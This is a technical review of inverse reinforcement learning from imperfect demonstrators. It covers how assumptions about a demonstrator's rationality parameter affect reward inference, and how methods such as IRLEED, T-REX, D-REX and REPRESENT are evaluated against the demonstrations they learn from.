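When rewards are limited in size, more data doesn't correct the error from guessing β too low. Suppose a courier with β = 1 values a dry route over a muddy one by 2 and a short route over a long one by 1, and we know that neither difference exceeds 2. A learner that assumes β = 0.25 needs differences of 8 and 4 to explain the courier's choices. The limit cuts both to 2, so the learner rates a long dry route and a short muddy one equally, although the courier prefers the long dry one. A learner that assumes β = 4 infers differences of 0.5 and 0.25 and ranks the routes correctly, so in this example it is safer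 to guess too high.

### A careful and a careless demonstrator

Now suppose two demonstrators share a reward under which A is better than B by 1, and the learner has this record of their choices:

| Demonstrator | β | Took A | Took B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Careless | 0.2 | 12 | 18 |

The careless demonstrator takes A 55% of the time in the long run, and has about a 7% chance of doing this badly in 30 choices. If we pool the records and assume the same β for both demonstrators, B has been chosen 18 times and A 17 times, so the learner picks B.

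If we use the right β for each demonstrator, the inferred gap has the same sign as the weighted vote Σ βᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ), where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are how many times demonstrator i chose A and B. Each choice by the careful demonstrator then counts as much as fifteen by the careless one. The vote is 3 × 5 − 0.2 × 6 = 13.8, so the learner picks A.

In this case, the pooled learner would also choose correctly given enough data, because both people take A more often than B. That is no longer true if the two demonstrators face different choices. Suppose the careful one (β = 3) only chooses between short and long routes, whose true rewards differ by 1, and a careless one (β = 0.5) only chooses between dry and muddy routes, whose true rewards differ by 2. The log-odds of their choices are 3 and 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers that shortness is worth 3 and dryness is worth 1. It therefore prefers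 a short muddy route to a long dry one, although the muddy route is worse by 1, and more demonstrations would not correct this.

Estimating a separate β for each person doesn't solve this second problem. Only the ratio between the two βs matters, and we can measure it only where both people face the same choice, or choices linked by the same features. If their choices aren't connected in either way, every ratio fits the data equally well.

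### Is it safer to guess low?

Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β with QVIRL, their variational method. They picked four values that produced clearly different behaviour in small grids, from random to optimal, and trained the learner under every combination of true and assumed β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. With more data, the true value explained the behaviour better. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate.

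The experiment compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. It didn't measure return, and a greedy policy can earn the maximum return even when the learner only slightly favors the best action. In their other experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL the β that had generated the demonstrations, so those scores don't reflect the effect of a wrong guess. They suggest inferring β along with the Q-values as future work.

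Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* why overestimating β can be so damaging. Under the true reward, the model gives a choice that loses L a probability of at most exp(−βL). For the courier's detour round the bridge, which loses 4, raising β from 1 to 3 lowers this limit from 1.8% to about 6 in a million, so a single slip nearly rules out the true reward. As β falls towards zero, the learner stays closer to its prior, which limits the damage from any one mistake.

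They also argue that a low guess costs nothing if the person is in fact perfect, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any β. But their proof treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it changes with the reward, and the claim can fail when there are only a few candidate rewards. Suppose a perfect demonstrator faces two separate choices between A and B and takes A both times:

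| Candidate reward | A's lead in choice 1 | A's lead in choice 2 | Likelihood, β = 1 | Likelihood, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| False | 5 | −0.1 | 0.47 | 0.007 |

At β = 1, the learner favours the false reward and takes B in the second choice. Repeating the demonstrations only makes it more confident in that reward. So guessing a low β is a reasonable precaution when demonstrators are noisy and there is little data, but it isn't always safe.

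### Measuring β instead of guessing it

Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β by giving people a known reward to pursue. If one option's reward is 2 higher than the other's and a person picks it 73% of the time, then 2β = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, so β is about 0.5. The learner then uses this value to infer unknown rewards.

They tested this on grids with coloured squares and 1,000 candidate rewards. The learner could get demonstrations, comparisons between two runs, or emergency stops, where the person chooses when to halt a run. For each kind of feedback, simulated people gave five responses under each of four known rewards, then five more under the unknown one. With very noisy feedback, the fitted β led to much better policies than the default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true value.

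Fitting β sometimes helped even when simulated demonstrators had a systematic bias. It improved on the default for demonstrators who were short-sighted or cared too much about the best moment of a run, but not for optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for short-sighted demonstrators was similar across rewards, so a value measured under one reward carried over to another, but for optimists it varied. With all three biases, a learner using the fitted β often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

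The demonstrator's β also affects which type of feedback a learner should request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which the person chooses from every possible run, are the most informative only when the person is reliable. When β is low, a demonstration is often close to a random pick from a large set of mostly uninformative runs, while a well-chosen comparison offers just two informative ones. A learner that overestimates β may therefore request a demonstration when a comparison would be more informative, and then give the demonstration too much weight.

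In a user study with seven people, the researchers made demonstrations difficult by giving participants slippery controls. They estimated each β from four rewards and tested it on a fifth. Using the fitted β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner chose between the two types of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

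### Estimating each demonstrator's precision and bias

A learner can also try to use the demonstrations to estimate how reliable each person is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani present IRLEED, which gives each demonstrator i two parameters. The precision βᵢ is the usual rationality parameter, and the bias εᵢ is the difference between the reward the demonstrator pursues and the true one. If the true reward is θ·f(s,a), a weighted sum of features, demonstrator i is soft-optimal with precision βᵢ for the reward (θ + εᵢ)·f(s,a).

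IRLEED looks for the values of θ, εᵢ and βᵢ that make all the demonstrations most probable together. Let mᵢ be the feature totals in demonstrator i's runs minus the totals that the current model predicts. The method computes each demonstrator's predicted policy, then changes the parameters in these directions:

- **Shared reward θ:** Σ βᵢmᵢ
- **Bias εᵢ:** βᵢmᵢ
- **Precision βᵢ:** (θ + εᵢ)·mᵢ

The first line is a weighted vote like the one above, in which precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward. The third line compares the return of the model's policy with the demonstrator's, under the reward that the demonstrator seems to pursue. The method lowers βᵢ if the policy's return is higher and raises βᵢ if the policy's return is lower.

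The true θ is among the best-fitting solutions, but so are many others, because adding an amount to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ doesn't change anyone's predicted behaviour. The shared reward could even be zero, with each person's whole reward counted as bias. To discourage this, the practical version penalises the squared size of the biases.

Using the penalty amounts to assuming that demonstrators' biases roughly cancel out. If we hold the precisions fixed and make the penalty light, the shared reward becomes the average of the rewards that the demonstrators seem to pursue. Suppose the true value of crossing a bridge is 10. If three couriers value it at 9, 10 and 11, the method correctly estimates 10, but if all three value it at 12, it estimates 12. IRLEED can therefore remove biases that average out across people, but not a bias that everybody shares.

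Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if each demonstrator supplies the same number of runs, the policy that ordinary maximum entropy IRL fits to the pooled data earns exactly the demonstrators' average return. As with a single demonstrator, this limit does not apply to the greedy policy. They give no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward.

### How well IRLEED performed

In the first experiment, five simulated demonstrators each supplied 40 runs on a grid. Across 121 combinations of precision and bias, with 100 repetitions each, IRLEED improved on maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3%. The advantage was largest with strongly biased demonstrators, especially precise ones. In one map, the demonstrators visited one corner too often, so ordinary IRL overestimated its reward. IRLEED largely corrected this error.

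The next tests used Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and a simulated moon landing. There were three demonstrators and 30 repetitions. The baselines were IQ-Learn, on which Beliaev and Pedarsani built this version of IRLEED, and ILEED, an earlier method that estimates precision but clones behaviour and ignores bias. The table gives returns as a multiple of the best demonstrator's, for learners that couldn't interact with the environment:

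| Task | Demonstrators' flaws | Average demonstrator | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Noise and bias | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole | Bias only | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Moon landing | Noise and bias | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Moon landing | Bias only | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

IRLEED outperformed even the best demonstrator in all four cases, but the best demonstrators weren't very good. In the moon-landing task with noise and bias, the best one scored 171, compared with 277 for the best of a group without those flaws. The test also suited the method, because the researchers generated the demonstrators by adding a random bias to good Q-values and then applying a softmax, which is close to how IRLEED models them.

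In a harder test with real human data, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined runs from a trained agent with recordings of skilled human players for two Atari games. The recordings came from web browsers, with different colours and frame rates, so every method did badly with the human data alone.

| Game | Data | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Agent | 783 | 754 | 768 |
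| Space Invaders | Agent and humans | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert | Agent | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert | Agent and humans | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Averaged over only five repetitions, adding the human data raised IRLEED's scores by 16% to 18% and hardly changed IQ-Learn's. These results suggest that knowing who supplied each run helps, but the "bias" here was mostly a difference in recording equipment.

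The last task, Hopper, uses a simulated one-legged robot. The training data was one run from each of three policies, with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED did better than IQ-Learn on this mixture but worse than a learner trained only on the best run, so it reduced the harm from the bad demonstrations but didn't remove it.

### Bounds instead of a noise model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise model with a declared bound on how far each demonstrator's return may fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. To make the bounds comparable, Kim and colleagues scale returns to a per-step average and require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

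Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow. It must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody visited before. If the earlier demonstrators covered ten pairs and the new one spends 30% of the time on other pairs, any bound below 0.3/10 = 0.03 rules out some rewards that were possible before.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the most that the truly optimal policy could fall short under any reward still in the set. They prove two limits on this mismatch, both assuming that the declared bounds don't exclude the target rewards.

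The first limit applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally. The mismatch is at most the mixture's average bound plus the total difference between how the mixture and the optimal policy divide their time. For a single choice, a demonstrator who takes the right option 99% of the time differs from the optimal policy by 0.02 in total. If that demonstrator's bound is 0.01, the mismatch is at most 0.03.

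The second limit doesn't need a nearly optimal mixture. Take any reward R under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. If that policy still beats some demonstrator by at least the demonstrator's bound minus δ, then the demonstrator falls short under R by more than

δ + (bound − δ) = bound,

so the learner can discard R. If every such reward fails in this way for at least one demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ. To guarantee the lead, Kim and colleagues require that the demonstrator be close to its bound under some acceptable reward, and that changing that reward to R widen the optimal policy's lead. They also show that, under a slightly stronger version of this condition, a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

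These guarantees cover the reward, and a small mismatch doesn't ensure a good policy. If A is the right option, a reward of 0.495 for A and 0.505 for B has a mismatch of only 0.01, yet a learner that optimises it always takes B. A reward that is close enough to constant satisfies any set of positive bounds. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms, by the largest margin, a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

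### When the estimators stay wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy and ranking estimators can keep a large mismatch even when the first limit is as close to zero as we like. In a version of their maximum entropy example, one good demonstrator takes the better option, A, 99% of the time, and 300 bad ones always take B. If the learner assumes β = 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones, the weighted vote is 10 × 0.98 = 9.8 for A and 0.1 × 300 = 30 for B, so the estimator prefers B. Enough bad demonstrators will outvote the good one however small a positive β we give them.

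With declared bounds, the 300 bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, so their number doesn't matter. The good demonstrator's bound of 0.01 excludes every reward that favours B by more than about 0.0101, but the learner still has to choose among the rest. If its baseline is a coin toss, the average demonstrator takes B more often than the baseline does, so the selection rule picks the reward that favours B by 0.0101, and the learner takes B. If the baseline always takes B, the rule picks the reward that favours A by 1. The coin toss violates the rule's assumption because it earns more than the average demonstrator, but we could only know that if we already knew that B is bad.

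The ranking example uses three options, of which A is best. One demonstrator always takes A, two take A 5% of the time and B otherwise, and one always takes C. The learner is given three correct comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who takes C. Two of these comparisons mostly favour B and one favours A, so the estimator gives B all the reward. But if the learner is also given the comparisons ranking the demonstrator who always takes A above each of the two who mostly take B, the same estimator gives A all the reward.

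### Grids and language models

In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues placed 20 portals on a 20-by-20 grid. Each demonstrator used the portals it knew about and otherwise followed the best route without them. In one case, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table gives the mismatch of the chosen reward, averaged over 20 maps:

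| Case | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more striking because the method combined what the demonstrators knew even though none of them was good. But the maximum entropy learner assumed β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the comparison doesn't show how IRLEED would have done. It also doesn't show the true return of the learned policies.

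The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made a dummy call whenever another tool was needed. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a correct sequence above one with at most one error. With bounds, this rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward, apparently because it had learned to favour the common dummy calls.

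The bounds are also guesses about rationality. The real courier falls short of the best return by 0.49, so a bound of 0.3 in the same units would exclude the true reward. A very loose bound excludes almost no rewards. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

### When β changes over time or between choices

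A single demonstrator can also be more careful at some times than at others. A new courier might take the better of two routes 52% of the time in the first month and 75% in the sixth. If the reward hasn't changed, β has risen about fourteenfold. A learner that assumes a constant β still prefers the better route here, but it can go wrong if the early and late records cover different choices, as it did with the two demonstrators who never faced the same choice.

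A changing β can't explain a change in the courier's favourite route. Suppose they take the canal path on 30% of mornings in the first month, 50% in the second and 70% in the third. The pooled data show no preference. If the courier is still learning, the last month is the best guide and the canal path is better. If they are becoming careless or picking up a bad habit, the first month is the best guide and the high street is better. The route choices don't show which is happening, so the learner needs other information to infer the better route.

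β can also depend on which features the options differ in. A courier can read distances off a map but may have to guess how muddy a path is. They might then have β = 3 for choices about distance and β = 0.5 for choices about mud. This produces the same log-odds as the careful and careless demonstrators above, and a learner that assumes one β again gives distance too much weight and sends people down the short muddy route.

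We can't tell from these choices alone whether the courier cares more about distance or just judges it more accurately. Measuring β under a known reward could distinguish the two. We could pay the courier a fixed amount for each dry route on some days and the same amount for each short route on others, then count the errors. If they often take muddy routes even when paid to avoid them, their apparently weak preference for dry routes is at least partly due to poor judgement.

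## What have experiments found, and how was better performance measured?

A learner that correctly infers a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's reward can outperform the demonstrator by acting greedily. However, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, write that existing IRL methods have a "critical flaw" because they can't significantly outperform the demonstrator. They argue that these methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear near-optimal, so a learner that optimises it does about as well as the demonstrator. Their examples include Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and Ziebart's maximum entropy method, but both allow for mistakes by the demonstrator.

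### Why ordinary methods often only tie

Many methods never compute a greedy policy for an inferred reward. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, including Ziebart, note in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) that methods that match the demonstrators' feature totals only equal their average performance. The usual baseline in experiments is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy earns more reward the harder its behaviour is to distinguish, so a policy that succeeds completely behaves just like the demonstrator, mistakes included. A new method that beats GAIL therefore hasn't necessarily beaten the greedy policy for a Boltzmann-inferred reward.

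How much the learned policy improves on the demonstrator also depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. Suppose a robot can run at any whole-number speed from 1 to 5, and its true reward is its speed. A half-trained demonstrator runs at speed 1 on 30% of steps, 2 on 60% and 3 on 10%, for an average of 1.8. If the inferred reward can take any value at each speed, maximum likelihood gives the highest reward to the most common speed. The greedy policy then runs at 2, only slightly faster than the demonstrator's average.

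The result is worse if the inferred reward has to be a fixed weight times the speed. A robot that picked speeds at random would average 3, so the Boltzmann model can fit an average of 1.8 only with a negative weight (about −0.73 if β = 1). The greedy policy then runs at 1, so Brown and colleagues are right about this demonstrator. The half-trained robot isn't Boltzmann-rational, because a Boltzmann-rational robot would choose the best speed most often.

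If someone tells the learner that running at 3 was better than running at 1, the weight has to be positive. The greedy policy then runs at 5, faster than anything in the demonstrations.

### T-REX: learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues built a method on this idea, called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). It works as follows:

1. Someone ranks a few demonstrations from worst to best. T-REX needs only a record of the states, without the actions.
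2. The algorithm picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a short snippet from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked one as better. It repeats this thousands of times. Some labels are wrong, because a good run can contain bad stretches.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each state. Training adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

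If R̂(i) and R̂(j) are the total rewards that the network assigns to snippets i and j, the probability of the label "j is better" in step 3 is

P(j better than i) = exp(R̂(j)) / (exp(R̂(i)) + exp(R̂(j))).

With total rewards of 3 for run j and 1 for run i, the probability that j is ranked above i is 88%. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, applied to the person who ranks the runs instead of the demonstrator. T-REX has no model of the demonstrator's mistakes, so any improvement comes from the rankings. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the rankings poorly, because it gives every label a probability of only 50%.

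Brown and colleagues estimate in their follow-up paper that each correct comparison of a random pair of runs halves the remaining set of wrong rewards, so seven would rule out 99% of all wrong rewards. A ranking of 12 demonstrations supplies 66 comparisons, although some of them rule out the same rewards.

In the first experiments, the demonstrators were simulated robots whose training had stopped early. The table shows how far each robot travelled with the weakest and strongest sets of demonstrations, and how far a robot trained on the true reward could go.

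| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weakest | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, strongest | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, weakest | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, strongest | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant, weakest | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, strongest | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

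T-REX usually far outperformed the best demonstration, but did much worse with the stronger Ant demonstrations. GAIL beat the best demonstration on Hopper, so even a method designed to imitate can sometimes outperform its demonstrator.

T-REX's average score was higher than the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it averaged 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze, it averaged 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

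The rankings in these tests came from the true scores, which a real learner wouldn't have. When Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari runs instead, the workers' majority choices agreed with the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

The researchers also ranked the robots' runs by when they occurred in training, counting later runs as better. This method worked about as well in most cases. It assumes that the demonstrator is improving. Under the same assumption, a courier whose favourite route has changed would be learning rather than getting careless.

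### D-REX: making rankings out of noise

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their paper also contains the sufficient condition for outperforming a demonstrator. D-REX generates its own ranking:

1. Clone the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of added noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts as usual. The Atari experiments used five levels, from 0.02 to 1, with 20 runs at each.
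3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

The method assumes that the clone is much better than random, so adding noise makes it worse. If there are many possible actions and the clone takes the best one 60% of the time, random actions on half the steps lower this to about 30%. The method gives a higher reward to whatever increases as the noise falls, such as forward speed. The policy can then increase it beyond the demonstrator's level.

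The next table gives true scores. The last column is for a control agent that saw no demonstrations and earned one point for each step of the game it survived.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
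| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every one of the nine tasks except Pong. Its worst score was also higher than the demonstrator's in six of the seven Atari games.

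D-REX improves on the demonstrator by learning from a ranking, which it produces by assuming that less noisy runs are better. It can therefore fail on systematic mistakes for much the same reason as the Boltzmann model. Suppose a courier passes ten junctions each morning, taking the correct turning 90% of the time at each of the first nine and the wrong turning 90% of the time at the last. Random turns make the courier worse at nine junctions and better at one, so D-REX is right to rank the less noisy runs higher. But the wrong turning at the last junction also becomes more common as the noise falls, so D-REX is likely to reward it. A person ranking the courier's runs could correct this mistake.

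Brown and colleagues gave D-REX extra information in their Atari experiments, although they describe it as needing none. Without examples of an agent doing nothing, the learned policy would sometimes sit at the start screen and collect small rewards indefinitely, so they added four runs of an agent doing nothing for each game and ranked them last. That ranking is a reasonable assumption for most games, but it didn't come from the demonstrations.

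### How high was the bar?

The demonstrators were easy to beat. Brown, Goo and colleagues compare T-REX with an earlier method whose demonstrations were, on average, 38 times better. In the seven games with scores for both, T-REX beat the stronger demonstrations only in Breakout. In Seaquest, T-REX scored 747, above its own best demonstration of 600 but far below the stronger demonstration's 101,120. T-REX hadn't seen the stronger demonstrations, so this isn't a fair test of the method, but it shows that a learner can outperform its demonstrator and still score low. Improving on stronger demonstrations is hard even for a learner that knows the true reward. One earlier algorithm had both demonstrations and true scores, and it beat the best demonstration in only 14 of 41 games.

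Using half-trained agents as demonstrators has another advantage. The learned policies were trained with PPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm that produced the demonstrators, and the researchers knew that PPO could score higher than the demonstrators with more training on the true reward. They would not have had this assurance with human demonstrators.

The Atari scores in both papers, and D-REX's robot scores, are the best of three training runs that differ only in their random seed. T-REX's robot results are averages over five runs. If the results of such runs are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers used the true score to pick the best run. Someone training a household robot wouldn't have that score, and might end up with the worst of the three. However, comparing the learner's average with the best demonstration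 is a strict test.

Q*bert is the least convincing success. D-REX's very high score came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations did. Its learned reward predicted the true score poorly in this game, so the result is weak evidence that T-REX had inferred the demonstrator's aims.

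In the control experiment, an agent that had never seen a demonstration beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games just by trying to survive. D-REX's learned rewards were always positive in Atari, so they also encouraged survival. D-REX did better than the control in every game except Pong, and the control made no progress in Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can survive by doing nothing. D-REX's lead over the control is therefore the fairest measure of what it learned. In Beam Rider and Q*bert, that lead is much smaller than its lead over the demonstrations.

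A bonus for survival may also explain GAIL's success on Hopper. Its reward is −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the demonstrator's. This is always positive, so it rewards the robot for staying upright longer. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare versions of methods like GAIL. In tasks where better runs last longer, including Hopper, this reward did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when they removed the incentive to prolong a run. They concluded that the bias in the reward, more than imitation, drove much of the learning.

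### Separating the task from personal style

A later method, from *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation* (Zheng, Zhou and Chen, 2023), starts with one good run and one bad run. It splices pieces of the two together to create intermediate runs and ranks each by how much of the good run it contains. It then trains a reward in the same way as T-REX, so its gains also depend on a ranking.

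Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, study demonstrators who make mistakes and differ in style. Their method, REPRESENT, requires the style of each demonstration as an input. For each style, it learns an initial reward and policy, adds noise to the policy, and fits a smooth curve relating the amount of noise to performance under the initial reward. It then trains a shared reward for the task and a separate reward for each style, so that together they reproduce these curves. A penalty keeps the style rewards small, which pushes whatever the styles have in common into the shared reward.

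Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on simulated robots with two styles of demonstration. The next table compares the average scores of policies that optimise the shared reward with those of methods trained on the combined demonstrations.

| Task | Average demonstration | REPRESENT | D-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,393 | 1,692 | 0.9 | 1,102 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,208 | 3,540 | 3,149 | 960 |
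| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 9,351 | 83 | 723 |

The gain comes from the added noise and the style labels. D-REX, which learned from demonstrations in mixed styles without labels, beat the average demonstration in only one of these three tasks. The tasks also differed from those in the original D-REX experiments, since a Hopper run no longer ended when the robot fell over.

REPRESENT can also optimise the combined reward for one style. This raised the HalfCheetah score for the first style from 1,243 to 3,930, which Xue and colleagues report as 316%, the ratio of the two scores. That ratio depends on where the scale starts, since adding 1,000 to every score would lower it to 220% without changing the robot's behaviour. When the researchers added a third style, the score for the first fell to 2,279, still well above the demonstrations.

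### Beating the demonstrator on every feature

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people faced with a hard task often settle for a result that is good enough. In their method, the designer lists features that should be small, such as a moon lander's distance from the pad, its tilt and its rate of spin. The learner then tries to beat each demonstration by a margin on all the features at once, without inferring what counts as good enough.

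If f is the total for one feature, the penalty on that feature is

max(0, α(f(learner) − f(demonstration)) + 1).

The margin is 1/α. Suppose α = 1 and the demonstration's total for distance from the pad is 5. A learner with a total of 6 has a penalty of 2, one with 4.5 has a penalty of 0.5, and one with 3 has no penalty. If the penalty is zero on every feature, the learner outperforms the demonstration whatever positive weights the demonstrator gives the features.

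As in Syed and Schapire's approach, the gain comes from the designer's knowledge of whether higher or lower values of each feature are better, not from a noise model. However, this learner tries to beat individual demonstrations, while Syed and Schapire's only has to beat the demonstrators' average.

With 100 machine-made demonstrations per task, the main version of the method beat the average demonstration in all five tasks. It beat the best demonstration in only two, scoring 198 against 194 at balancing a pole and 1,591 against 1,483 on HalfCheetah. The method's scores are averages over three seeds, not its best runs. GAIL beat the best demonstration in the same two tasks, scoring 200 and 1,595. GAIL's results are further evidence against a strict version of the claim that ordinary methods can't outperform the demonstrator.

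Shah and colleagues also measured how often a learned policy was at least as good as a demonstration on every feature, and compared this with how often another demonstration was. A policy can do well on this measure and poorly on return, or the reverse. T-REX balanced the pole almost perfectly, scoring 199, but it moved the cart much more than the demonstrators did, so it almost never matched them on every feature. On Hopper, GAIL was 6.4 times as likely as a demonstration to pass this test, but its return was 601, below the demonstrators' average of 858. Return is the better measure if we know the true reward, but if we don't know how the demonstrator weighs steadiness against keeping the pole upright, a policy that is better on both is a safer choice.

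Unlike these methods, IRLEED models how the demonstrator chooses each action. It also outperformed the best demonstrator, though in simulated tests that suited it.

### People as demonstrators

Most of this evidence comes from machine-made demonstrations, which may be easier to learn from. Shah and colleagues note that people often do the same task in different ways and make less regular mistakes. The next table gives results for human demonstrators. T-REX learned from novice Atari players, with rankings based on their true scores, and focused satisficing learned from non-experts who used a game controller to land a simulated spacecraft.

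| Task | Method | Average person | Best person | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | T-REX | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | T-REX | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | T-REX | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | T-REX | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | T-REX | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Moon landing | Focused satisficing | 173 | 303 | 193 |

T-REX beat the best player in three of the five games. It failed in the other two, which involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives at once, much as it had in Hero.

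In the moon-landing task, focused satisficing outperformed the average human demonstrator but not the best one. No other method beat the average, with GAIL scoring −254 and T-REX −569. The result depended on the details of the method, since four other versions of focused satisficing scored between −487 and 6. When the demonstrations were machine-made, four of the five versions scored at least 266.

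REPRESENT's human test used demonstrations from the experimenters, who moved a robot arm with a keyboard to push a kettle onto a burner. The score is minus the total distance between the kettle and its target, so higher is better. Demonstrators who pushed the body of the kettle averaged −122.9, and a policy trained on the combined reward for that style scored −121.9. Those who used the handle averaged −174.5, and the policy for that style scored −169.2. The policy trained on the shared reward scored −106.5, a clearer improvement but far smaller than the threefold gain on HalfCheetah.

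Orsini and colleagues found that the source of the demonstrations can change which method works best. For tasks such as opening a door with a robot hand, they had recordings of both human operators and trained agents. GAIL's reward worked best with human demonstrations, while a different formula, ln D − ln(1 − D), worked best with those from agents. Agents learning to open the door from human demonstrations did better when the method ignored the person's actions and used only the resulting states. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are "not a good proxy for human data". A designer who tests methods on demonstrations from half-trained agents may therefore choose the wrong one for learning from people.
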